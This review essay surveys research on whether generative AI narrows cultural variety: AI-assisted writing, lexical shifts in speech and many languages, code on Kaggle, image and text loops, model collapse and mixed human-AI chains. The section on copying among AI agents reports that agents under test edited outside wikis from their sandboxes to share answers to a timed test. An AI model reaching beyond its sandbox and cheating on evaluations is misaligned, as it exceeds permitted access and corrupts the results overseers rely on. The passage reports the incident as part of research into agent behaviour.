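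Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by about as much in the American texts as in the Indian ones. Another possible reason is that some writers with AI kept the Indian subject but left out much of what made it specific. One unaided writer described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. A writer with AI mentioned lamps and fireworks but not the goddess, and accepted phrases about family gatherings, happiness and warmth. An unaided description of biryani mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices".

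The evidence that AI changed people's choice of subject is weaker. No Indian who wrote without AI chose sushi as a favourite food, but sushi appeared in three texts by Indians who used it. If three of the 60 Indians would have written about sushi anyway, all three would have landed in the AI group by chance 21% of the time. The share who wrote about Christmas barely changed, from 12.5% to 13.9%. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54% to 44%, a difference also too small to be conclusive in groups of this size.

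### Did the Indians move toward the Americans?

Agarwal and colleagues also compared texts when only one of the two nationalities had used AI, to find out which group's writing had become more like the other's. The table shows how much similarity rose in each case, compared with when neither group used AI, in standard deviations of the scores (Cohen's *d*).

| Texts compared | Rise in similarity |
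|---|---|
| Indians with AI and unaided Americans | 0.22 |
| Americans with AI and unaided Indians | 0.12 |
| Indians with AI and Americans with AI | 0.44 |

The researchers conclude that AI pulled Indian writing toward American writing more than the reverse, but they did not test whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance. Their significance tests also treat each pair of texts as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The comparison of unaided writers uses 2,784 pairs from only 53 people, and each Indian text appears in 29 pairs.

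The difference could also have arisen even if GPT-4o didn't favor American style. The Indians took more of their text from the model, so their writing would have changed more even if GPT-4o's style were equally far from both countries' styles. If AI makes texts blander, it may also make them more similar to almost all other texts, including those by unaided Americans. A better test would check whether the assisted Indian texts moved closer to unaided American writing than to unaided Indian writing. The experiment also used only one model, from 2024, so it cannot show whether a model with different defaults would shift people's writing in another direction.

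Vocabulary provides somewhat better evidence of the direction of change. Without AI, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did. With AI, the Indians' vocabulary became as varied as the Americans', which stayed the same. If GPT-4o had pulled both groups toward a style of its own, the Americans' vocabulary should have changed too, unless GPT-4o's was already about as varied as theirs.

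*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) covers 5.6 million English-language publications from 2021 to 2024 by authors from non-English-speaking countries. After 2022, publications written with generative AI moved closer to American scientific writing than other publications did. This fits the earlier finding that British abstracts looked more American after GPT-4o rewrote them. However, authors chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been trying harder to write like Americans.

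*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) found that scientific writing from non-English-speaking countries diverged from that of English-speaking countries after ChatGPT's release, which seems to be evidence against a shift toward the dominant style. In 2024, writing changed more in countries such as China and Japan, whose languages differ greatly from English, than in English-speaking countries. Writing from Germany and France changed in much the same way as writing from English-speaking countries.

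Both results can be true because the studies make different comparisons. One compares AI-assisted papers with unassisted papers by similar authors, and the other compares whole groups of countries. AI-assisted prose may also resemble American prose in some features and differ from it in others. For example, a Japanese author's sentences might become more American while the author uses "delve" more often than Americans do.

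### Whose traits does polished writing suggest?

In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati and colleagues examined more than 880,000 texts in seven datasets. For the rewriting experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT. Variance in writing complexity fell in most cases. It rose by 23% when Llama corrected the papers' syntax and grammar, but that increase could be due to chance.

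The researchers also tracked writing published from 2018 onward, including 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 computer science abstracts. The variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but then fell almost three times as fast. A higher share of AI-written text helped predict later changes in variance on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not in local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the analysis uses 20 months of past values from a series of only 83 months. The collections also include texts written mostly by AI, so a fall in variance doesn't mean that people had changed how they write without AI.

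Sourati and colleagues also used the trait classifiers described earlier to find out whose style the rewritten texts resemble. The scores in the table are accuracies from 0 to 1. The last column shows how the classifiers' guesses shifted after GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Shift in the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | Older |
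| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | Male |
| US party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | Democratic |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | Less empathetic |
| Moral concerns | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | Stronger |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | More open and agreeable, less extraverted |

Rewriting removed nearly all the information the classifiers could use to predict an author's age, but only part of the information about the other traits. The shifts toward older and Democratic authors were large, while those toward male and less empathetic authors were small.

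Sourati and colleagues describe the gains as an amplification of dominant characteristics. That description fits gender better than party, since Democrats aren't clearly dominant over Republicans in the United States. A classifier may also default to one label when a text is unlike its training data, as Utami and Sasano's classifier did when it labelled rewritten abstracts Korean. Similarly, the classifier used by Sourati and colleagues may simply label formal prose "older". The results are therefore strong evidence that rewriting hides who wrote a text, but weaker evidence that it makes people sound like a particular group. The six traits also don't include nationality, ethnicity or dialect.

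### ChatGPT's favourite words in speech

Unscripted speech is a better test than writing of whether people adopt ChatGPT's vocabulary, because speakers usually choose their words as they talk. An email may contain words that ChatGPT supplied and the sender never adopts. In the 2026 update of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 English-language podcast episodes after removing scripted ones with an audio classifier.

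They first had GPT models edit human texts, and ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the edited versions than in the originals. Then they built a synthetic control for each word to estimate how common it would have been without ChatGPT. The control is a weighted mix of other words that followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that the models use about as often as people do.

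Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than its control (95% interval 22% to 63%). It was 32% more common in education podcasts, 31% in business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, but 7% less common than its control in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers treated each of 28 earlier dates as the release date, these words showed almost no change on average.

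Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in the general sample. By then, many people had learned to recognise the word as a sign of AI, and newer GPT models used it less. Other words typical of AI, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained more common. People may therefore abandon a form once it makes them sound like a chatbot, but they cannot deliberately avoid forms they haven't noticed.

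The rise of "delve" looks more like a content bias that speakers picked up from the model than like conformity. "Delve" is much rarer than "explore" or "examine", so a bias toward common words would have made it rarer still. ChatGPT seems to have changed what people say, but the podcasts don't show the words it favours driving out others, since the words it avoids did not become less common.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers chose at random which one the chatbot would use. While playing, participants described the pictures aloud and used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present and still used the chatbot's word 58%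 of the time and the alternative 23%. Asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything unusual about the chatbot's vocabulary.

People also pick up words from each other, and the researchers consider the effect comparable to what studies of human conversation have found. But the experiment covered only one session and used pairs such as "cup" and "mug", in which neither word belongs to a minority culture. Someone from Singapore might be less willing to replace "chope" with "reserve" than a participant was to switch from "cup" to "mug", because "chope" also shows where the speaker comes from.

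### The same preferences in 34 languages

A model could also spread habits from one language to others. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, 5,180 of the model's endings contained "emphasize", compared with 16 of the journalists'. The model overused verbs with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns such as "importance" in 20, and adjectives such as "innovative" in 18.

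Juzek then checked how common each language's 20 most overused words were in news from 2023 and 2024. They had become more common in 26 of the 34 languages, with an average increase of 15.1% across all 34. Comparison words, which the model and the journalists used about equally often, became 4.5% less common. The largest increases in overused words were in Romanian (89%) and German (71%), compared with 26% in English.

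Juzek suggests that the shared preferences may come from English, with models learning them from mostly English training text, or from feedback about English answers, and carrying them into other languages. In that case, Romanian journalists who use AI could be picking up habits from English-language AI prose while writing in Romanian. But the study does not test this explanation, and people who rate answers in other languages may also reward emphatic prose. Models also differ in their habits. In English, GPT's ranking of overused words correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but only 0.46 with Gemini's.

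The change over time is only a correlation, and the mix of websites in the news collection varies from year to year. The overused words became less common in eight languages, with falls of 33% in Persian, 30% in Japanese and 22% in Korean. The Korean decline may be an artifact of the news collection, since *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports a shift in academic writing. The average increase was 9.9% when measured with 50 overused words per language instead of 20.

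GPT-4.1-mini is also newer than the news articles, so its list could include words that were already becoming popular for other reasons. Two results make this less likely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, ranked the English words similarly (correlation 0.92). And in ten languages with data back to 2012, the use of words for emphasis, importance and care was fairly stable until 2021, then rose sharply after 2022.

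### Do ideas converge as well as wording?

People can express different ideas in similar words, so a shared vocabulary doesn't prove that they think alike. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) defines homogenization as a loss of diversity in meaning. It combines 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A conference paper on the same meta-analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small but statistically significant overall effect (*d* = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than one from the unaided group about 59% of the time.

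Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Some studies found that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI, and others found a small effect in published essays and artworks. Both findings rest on few studies, and the meta-analysis includes little research on music.

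Computer code makes it easier to separate wording from ideas, because two programs can solve a problem the same way with different variable names. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning site, between 2019 and 2026. The study used one measure to compare the programs' literal code and an embedding model trained on code to compare their approaches.

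The clearest change concerned the random seed, a number that programmers set so that they can reproduce their results. Many choose 42 because of a joke in a novel by Douglas Adams. This was already a popular convention, used in about 42% of programs with a seed when ChatGPT came out, and by May 2026 the share was 91.9%. The share had been growing by 0.31 percentage points a month, and afterwards grew by about 1.23. (The paper's text gives the later rate as 0.92, but in its regression that figure is the increase in the rate.)

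The wording of contestants' code also became more similar overall, especially variable names and the commands for loading and plotting data. Burtch found no significant change in how similar their choices of machine-learning algorithm were. The results were much the same for contestants who had been taking part since before ChatGPT's release.

This does not rule out a convergence of ideas. The distance between programs changed by an estimated −0.0017 a month for literal code and −0.0007 for approach, but the 95% interval for approach (−0.0021 to 0.0006) includes a decline as fast as the one in literal code. Contests with more AI-written comments also had more similar code and more similar approaches, although the link with approach was only about half as strong. Burtch centred and rescaled the embeddings, the step that reversed a result in Liu and Shu's re-analysis, but a second measure without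 the rescaling also showed convergence only in the literal code.

Burtch attributes the difference to what people delegate. A Kaggle contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but let it choose the variable names, so only the names converge. The same could be true of the Indian writers, who mostly chose their own festivals but let GPT-4o supply some of the description. But someone who asks AI how to improve public transport delegates the idea itself, which might explain why the meta-analysis found the strongest effect in such tasks. Kaggle contestants also compete for a place on a leaderboard, which gives them a reason to be original that people writing routine letters don't have.

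### Which studies show movement toward a dominant group?

The table separates evidence that people's work became more alike from evidence about what it moved toward.

| Study | Did the work become more alike? | What did it move toward? |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Yes | American writing, though the evidence is limited |
| *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* | Only similarity to American writing tested | American scientific writing |
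| *Large language models reshape the language of science* | No, countries diverged | Away from the writing of English-speaking countries |
| Sourati and colleagues | Yes | Text that classifiers label older, male and Democratic |
| Yakura and colleagues | Not tested | ChatGPT's favourite words, some only for a time |
| Juzek | Not tested | GPT's favourite words, possibly from English |
| De Rooij and Biskjaer | Yes, slightly | Not tested |
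| Burtch | Yes in literal code, unclear in approach | A seed that was already popular |

The two studies that found movement toward American writing both compared AI-assisted work with a sample of American writing. Most of the others found that people's language became more alike or picked up a model's own habits. These effects are hard to separate from a shift toward American writing because a model's style is partly American and partly its own. Repeating the experiment on Indian and American writers with a model whose first suggestions were biryani and Diwali would help separate them. If the Americans' writing then moved toward the Indians', the model's cultural defaults would matter. If both groups again produced bland descriptions of warmth and family, the problem would lie more in how models write than in which country's culture they default to.

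## Does the narrowing build up when models and people learn from earlier output?

Most of the experiments described so far cover a single step, in which a model answers a request or a writer accepts a suggestion. Small losses matter more when the output of one step becomes the input of the next. A detail with a 99% chance of surviving each step has a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps. At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%.

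Losses can build up without any new training when people or programs pass one model's output to another. They can also build up through training, because developers train new models on text and pictures that older models produced, and people who learn from a model write some of the text that later models learn from.

### Pictures and captions made from each other

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt, had a second model, LLaVA, describe the picture, and used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each, with varied prompts and seven temperature settings. One prompt described someone alone in nature who discovers an eight-page book written in a forgotten language (PetaPixel, *AI Image Generators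 Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles*, 2025). All the chains converged on generic scenes, with 12 dominant motifs such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the convergence also occurred with longer prompts and with four different image generators and four describers. In chains of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 rounds but sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later.

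A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, so the generator fills the gaps with its defaults. If a caption omits the number of pages in a book, later steps can't recover it. Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training pictures, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of". Defaulting to common subjects would resemble conformity, but a content bias toward picturesque scenes could have the same effect. Counting the lighthouses and palaces in the training data would help distinguish the two.

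Common and unusual subjects alike turned into the same scenes, so the experiment shows a loss of overall variety but not minority forms giving way to dominant ones. A better test of flattening would start with Hindu weddings and check whether white gowns appear. The chains also ran without anyone intervening, whereas a person using these systems would probably notice after a few rounds that the book had disappeared.

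### What text drifts toward

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran similar chains with text. They gave a language model a text written by a person and told it to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. A new copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.

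The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they fitted a line to the values at the start and end of the chains:

final value = I + s × initial value

If the slope *s* is 0, every chain ends at the same value wherever it starts, and if it is 1, the original differences remain. The value that a chain would leave unchanged is called an attractor and equals *I*/(1 − *s*), where *I* is the intercept. For example, if *I* is 10 and *s* is 0.2 for reading difficulty in years of schooling, texts that start at 5 and 20 years would end at 11 and 14, much closer to each other and to the attractor at 12.5.

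The attractors were stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Texts at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after one step, so testing single answers can miss changes that build up over repeated use. Fine-tuning changed the position and strength of the attractors, which suggests that developers have some control over the drift.

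None of the four properties is a cultural form. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield came closer to studying one in 2023, when they had language models retell stories in chains. Perez and colleagues note that these chains showed human-like content biases, including a bias toward gender stereotypes.

### Copying among AI agents

In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that they could edit a few small German wikis from inside their sandboxes, the closed environments where the tests ran. They used the wikis to share questions and answers from a timed test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) uses the edit history to compare what agents wrote with what they could see. Its main analysis covers 1,201 usernames, each roughly equivalent to one agent.

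The agents chose pages, usernames and wording roughly in proportion to each option's share of what they could see. An agent had about a one-in-five chance of choosing a page that took up a fifth of the list of recent edits. For wording, the researchers examined 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of the test. They plotted the probability that an agent used a form against the form's share on the page. The slope was 0.94 for terms coined on the wiki, 0.86 for typographic habits and 0.79 for near-synonyms such as "deadline" and "horizon".

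These agents were therefore not conformist in the technical sense, because conformist copying would give a slope above 1 near an even split. In the three-person model, for example, a conformity of D = 0.5 gives a slope of 1.25 at an even split. The result may not hold in other settings, since De Marzo and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which AI agents followed majorities strongly enough to coordinate in groups of more than a thousand.

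The agents also had habits of their own. Some wrote "CONFIRMED" in capitals even when the page contained only "confirmed". The researchers describe the probability of writing form A as

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ

where ρ is A's share on the page, and μ_A and μ_B are the rates at which agents write A or B whatever they see. If each generation of agents sees only the previous one's writing, A's share settles at μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B), regardless of where it started. Suppose that agents write the capitalized form out of habit 14% of the time and the lower-case form 2% of the time. The capitalized form would then rise from a 10% share to nearly half in four generations and eventually reach 87.5%.

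A model's habits can therefore replace a local form even if the model doesn't favour majorities. The wikis contained test notes rather than a minority language, but agents that habitually write "color" could affect a shared document in British English in the same way. Agents had only weak habits for terms coined on the wiki, and whichever form they used first had a large advantage.

Local copying also preserved some differences. When the majority on a page differed from recent edits elsewhere, agents followed the page's majority 72% of the time. As a result, wording was fairly consistent within each page but differed between pages. This resembles the earlier case of communities that stay distinct because their members mostly copy one another.

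### How rare forms disappear in retraining

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, when developers train models on the output of earlier models. In the simplest experiments, a model learns from human text and writes a new collection of the same size. A second model learns only from that collection and writes another, and so on.

Rare forms tend to disappear first because each collection is a finite sample. If a word makes up one in 30,000 of the words a model produces, there is a 37% chance that it won't appear in a collection of 30,000 words. For a word five times as common, the chance is 0.7%. The next model can't learn a missing word from that collection, so the loss is usually permanent. This process is called drift, and it is also how a village can lose a form that only one person uses. It happens even if every model copies without bias, although learning errors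 and low sampling temperatures can add to the loss.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured the process with simple models that predict each word mainly from the two before it. One series of models learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another from *Moby-Dick*. The table shows how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) remained in the training text after 12 rounds, as a share of the starting number.

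| Training text in each round | Darwin | Melville |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 20% | 18% |
| Output plus 10% new human text | 49% | 47% |
| Output plus 30% new human text | 75% | 73% |
| Output plus 50% new human text | 86% | 87% |
| All earlier text, including the original | 100% | 100% |
| Only output that a reference model found most likely | 2% | 1% |

Unbiased copying alone predicts the first four rows to within one percentage point. In the last row, a conformist filter passed on to the next round only the generated sentences that a reference model, trained on separate human text, scored as most probable. Developers who select synthetic text for its resemblance to standard prose could remove rare forms in much the same way. With OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, keeping the half of the output that the model itself scored as most probable left 5% of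 the rare words after ten rounds, while keeping a random half left 57%. A filter that favoured rare words preserved more of them in the Darwin series, but also preserved the models' errors.

The arithmetic applies to any form with few examples, although the rare words in these books aren't themselves minority cultural forms. The risk of losing a form by chance depends heavily on the size of the collection. In a trillion-word collection, a dialect word that makes up a millionth of the text appears a million times, so chance alone is unlikely to remove it. Typicality bias and filters are a greater danger to such a word than drift. Drift mainly threatens forms that survive in a handful of documents, such as the vocabulary of a craft or a little-recorded verse form.

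### Keeping human text

Developers don't normally delete all human text before training a new model. In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse when synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data instead of replacing them. Le confirms this, although the 100% in the table is true by definition, since a word can't vanish if nothing is deleted from the collection. The word's share of the collection can still change, because if every round adds as much text as the original contained, human text makes up a tenth of the total after nine rounds.

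New human text also limits the damage when older text is discarded. One estimate puts generated content at about 30% of the internet in 2025, a smaller share than in any of the first four rows of the table. The web is also far larger than Le's collections. These figures make a general collapse of English-language models look unlikely, but the 30% is an average, and the share may differ greatly between languages.

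### Are smaller languages hit sooner?

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that collapse will first reach low-resource communities, meaning those with little text online or too little money and computing power to collect data and train models. These communities' languages and dialects are already rare in the training data, and rare material is lost first.

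Generated text may also make up a larger share of online text from poorer, less connected communities. Generating text is cheap almost everywhere, so its volume may roughly follow population, while the volume of human text online depends more on wealth and internet access. Suppose two communities of equal size each add 100 million generated words to the web, and one has 900 million human words there while the other has 25 million. Generated text then makes up 10% of the first community's total and 80% of the second's. A developer who trains on the second community's text would be much closer to the conditions in which collapse occurs.

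Replacing the lost material may be expensive. Jarvis and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which a tenfold cut in a model's error normally takes ten times as much data, but 100 times as much when 10% of the data are synthetic. They also cite an estimate that paying for training text at conservative wages would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. Communities that can't afford to pay for text might publish generated text to keep their language visible, and so degrade their own data. Programs that detect and remove AI-written text could worsen the narrowing if they mistake unusual human writing for machine output.

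The position paper contains little direct evidence. In a preliminary test, the researchers added generated sentences to human text in several languages and measured how predictable the mixture was to GPT-2, a model from 2019. All the languages became more predictable and began to overlap, with the largest shifts in Swedish and Polish, neither of which is among the languages with the least text online. GPT-2 also learned mainly from English, so the results may reflect that model more than current multilingual ones.

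Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge several counterarguments. If generated text makes up the same share of every language's data, languages with more data could suffer first, because in some models of collapse the damage grows with the amount of data. Collapse may also stabilize if enough human text remains. And users normally choose the language of an answer, so someone who asks for Albanian gets Albanian however rare it is in the model's overall output. This choice protects languages better than the forms within them, because few people request a particular regional word or rhythm, and more common forms can displace these whenever the model writes.

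### Stereotypes under repeated training

Retraining can also strengthen an association that is already common. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and retrained it on them, repeating the process five times. In one version the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in the other it received three real biographies as examples.

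After each round, the researchers tested how well the model could identify the professions of real men and women. A larger gap in the table means the model's performance differed more between the sexes. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gap, real openings | Gap, real examples | MMLU, real openings | MMLU, real examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
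| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 39.5% | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 35.5% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 33.8% | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 32.1% | 24.6% |

With real openings, the model became better at recognizing female nurses relative to male ones, and male professors relative to female ones. This fits the idea that retraining exaggerates existing associations. But with real examples, the gender gap grew for two rounds and then shrank almost to its starting point. By then the model scored no better than chance on the general test, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%, so the smaller gap may reflect lost ability rather than less bias.

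Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general performance declines. Results from the first round support this, but in later rounds the model's general knowledge also fell sharply. They also cite a fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, as a sign of improvement, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and machine-written text tends to be easy to predict. The experiment used one model with half a billion parameters and tested for gender stereotypes, so it provides only indirect evidence about dialects or traditions.

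### Would more models slow the collapse?

Developers could also spread the available text over several models. Hodel and West (2025) tried this in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, dividing a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, divided it equally and trained each copy on its share.

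A single model did best for the first two or three rounds because it had the most data. Over all ten rounds, four copies had the best average perplexity on human text. With a larger model, 16 copies did best. Adding 10% real text reduced the differences, but using several copies still gave better results in the long run.

Part of the benefit may come from giving each copy a smaller amount of poor-quality text, rather than from differences between the copies. The researchers also assigned text at random, so no copy represented a community. Average perplexity on Wikipedia would barely change if a model lost a few dialect words, and shuffling the output pools everyone's text. As the earlier calculation showed, pooling can make a form rare in the community where it was common. A model that kept learning from a community's own members would probably benefit that community more.

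The number of models can also overstate their diversity. Hodel and West measure diversity as the effective number of models, exp(−Σwᵢ ln wᵢ), where *wᵢ* is each model's share. If one model has 90% of the market and nine others split the rest equally, the effective number is only 1.7. Even 1.7 is too high unless the ten models differ completely, and models from different companies often give similar answers.

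### When people ask a model instead of finding out

Models change what people do, which affects the supply of new human text. Le analyses this with Rogers' paradox, named after the anthropologist Alan Rogers, who showed in 1988 that low-effort copying can spread through a population without making it better off.

In Le's version, some people find facts out for themselves at a cost *c* and are always right. Others ask a model for free and are right with probability *a*, the model's accuracy. Everyone gradually switches to whichever method pays better, and what people write becomes training data for the next model. In each generation a fraction *u* of the facts change. If a share *f* of the training text comes from people who found out for themselves, and copying is otherwise perfect, the next model's accuracy is

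a′ = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)a]

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it takes effort equivalent to 0.3, so people who find it themselves gain 0.7. A model that is right 90% of the time attracts more users. Fewer people then check the facts themselves, the training text goes out of date, and accuracy falls until asking the model is also worth only 0.7, which leaves the population no better off than without it. If 5% of facts change per generation, about 12% of the training text must still come from people who checked the facts themselves.

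The result depends on research being equally hard for everyone. When the difficulty varies, people who find research hardest do gain from the model. Users can also avoid the paradox if checking answers takes little effort. With the effort of a check set at 0.05, the average gain rises to about 0.93. Le tested these conclusions in simulations but not with real users.

The model is about facts with one right answer, so it doesn't describe a choice between two verse forms. It fits slang and customs better, because they change and people have to keep recording them. Foo and Li found that generative models can reproduce the Singaporean English of a particular period, which is an example of how text goes out of date. If members of a community stopped writing in their dialect, generative models could preserve an old version of it.

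### A model of group selection

Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, consider how AI might affect skills that build up over generations. Each person tries to copy the most skilled member of the group. Most fall short by an average error α, but results vary by an amount β, and a few people surpass their role model. In a group of *N* people, the best skill changes in each generation by about

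−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

AI reduces both the error and the variation. People who use AI as a complement take its suggestions but do most of the work themselves, while those who use it as a substitute leave most of the work to it. In one of the paper's examples, using AI as a complement cuts α by 20% and β by 5%, and using it as a substitute halves both. The table applies these figures to a group of 1,000 with α = 4 and β = 1, values chosen for illustration.

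| Everyone in the group uses | Average skill compared with the role model | Change in the best skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −3.4 | +3.5 |
| AI as a complement | −2.7 | +3.9 |
| AI as a substitute | −1.7 | +1.7 |

A substitute gives the average person the best immediate result, but the group's best skill grows half as fast as it would without AI. In the paper's simulation, the group using complements overtook the group using substitutes after 18 generations. When people could copy anyone else's way of using AI, substitutes still took over because their benefits come sooner.

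Boundaries between groups can change this outcome. If people mostly copy members of their own group, a group that uses complements has time to pull ahead, and other groups then adopt its approach. In one simulation, this happened when 85% of each person's contacts were reserved for their own group, but a wider set of runs with other settings required more than 90%.

Zhong and colleagues say the model lacks strong empirical support. It also reduces culture to a single scale of skill, on which two equally accomplished musical traditions would be identical. The results therefore concern variation in performance, although the strong boundaries they require are also needed for conformity to keep groups distinct.

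### Chains that mix people and AI

Experiments with real participants suggest that adding people to a chain can restore some variety. The clearest case in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), is an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants repeatedly chose and rewrote a neighbour's story. AI-only networks began with the most diverse stories but then converged, and networks that mixed people and AI eventually became more diverse than them. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and storylines.

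*Human-AI synergy supports collective creative search* (2026), which the review also covers, had similar results for a search task. AI-only groups settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds. Groups in which people and AI alternated performed better than human-only or AI-only groups, and kept more variation than the AI-only groups.

How much human involvement increases diversity depends on which part of the work people do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 333 people and a number of AI agents produced 427 stories in chains, with a different contributor at each stage (planning, writing, reviewing and revising). Independent raters found the all-AI stories more creative, but the all-human stories were more diverse. Adding a human planner to an AI chain increased diversity without lowering the creativity ratings, and the gain persisted through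 the later AI stages. Human revision also increased diversity but made the stories less creative, while human writing or reviewing increased diversity much less.

In this experiment, AI agents mostly kept and elaborated what they received, whereas people more often removed or transformed it. Shiiku and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The instructions may explain the difference, since asking an agent to revise a draft encourages it to keep more of the content than asking it to rewrite a neighbour's story. AI agents therefore don't seem to consistently discard or consistently preserve what people contribute.

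Mixing people and AI can also amplify a bias. The review describes an experiment in which Glickman and Sharot (2025) trained a network on human judgements that leaned one way 53% of the time. The network's judgements leaned that way 65% of the time. New participants who worked with it moved from 50% to 61%, but a similar chain of people only did not amplify the bias. For a choice between two options, a one-step rise from 53% to 65% corresponds to a sharpening exponent of about 5, far above the values estimated for popes' names.

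### Variety without minority forms

Greater variety doesn't guarantee that minority forms survive. Suppose that 80% of a community's songs follow one tradition and two others have 10% each. Later, the main tradition and one of the others have 50% each, and the third has disappeared. The music is now more varied by one measure, because the chance that two randomly chosen songs belong to the same tradition has fallen from 66% to 50%.

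The picture-loop experiments, the mixed-chain experiments and the search task all measure overall variety, and none tracks a particular minority form. Le's counts of rare words and the argument about low-resource languages are more relevant, but the counts come from small models, and the argument has little experimental support so far. The wiki record shows how a model's habits can displace a local convention, although the conventions there were only a few days old.

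## Can minority communities use generative models to strengthen their own forms?

People have long adapted foreign and mass-produced culture to their own purposes, so some researchers doubt that generative models will permanently flatten minority forms. The outcome may depend less on a model's defaults than on who uses it, who checks its output and who chooses its training data.

### Fewer languages, more new cultures

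Alberto Acerbi, the anthropologist who studied stories retold by language models, compares AI with earlier globalization (Liu Xia, 2026, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*). He argues that some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, are falling, but new cultures keep appearing on a smaller scale. According to the article, culture also resists homogenization because people want to be distinctive.

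Shanghai is an example. It opened to foreign trade as a treaty port in 1843, and over the next century its people mixed Chinese and Western elements into a local style called Haipai, which *From Remembering to Shaping* (Yang, Nah and colleagues, 2026) describes as part of the city's everyday architecture. Someone counting only purely Chinese buildings would have recorded a loss and missed that the city had gained a new style.

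Contact can also give people more cultural forms to draw on. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) cites cultural evolution research finding that larger and better connected societies tend to sustain more cultural variants. AI may have mixed effects. Burtch cites work by Zhou and Lee on a large digital art platform, where image generators narrowed some aspects of people's work and widened others.

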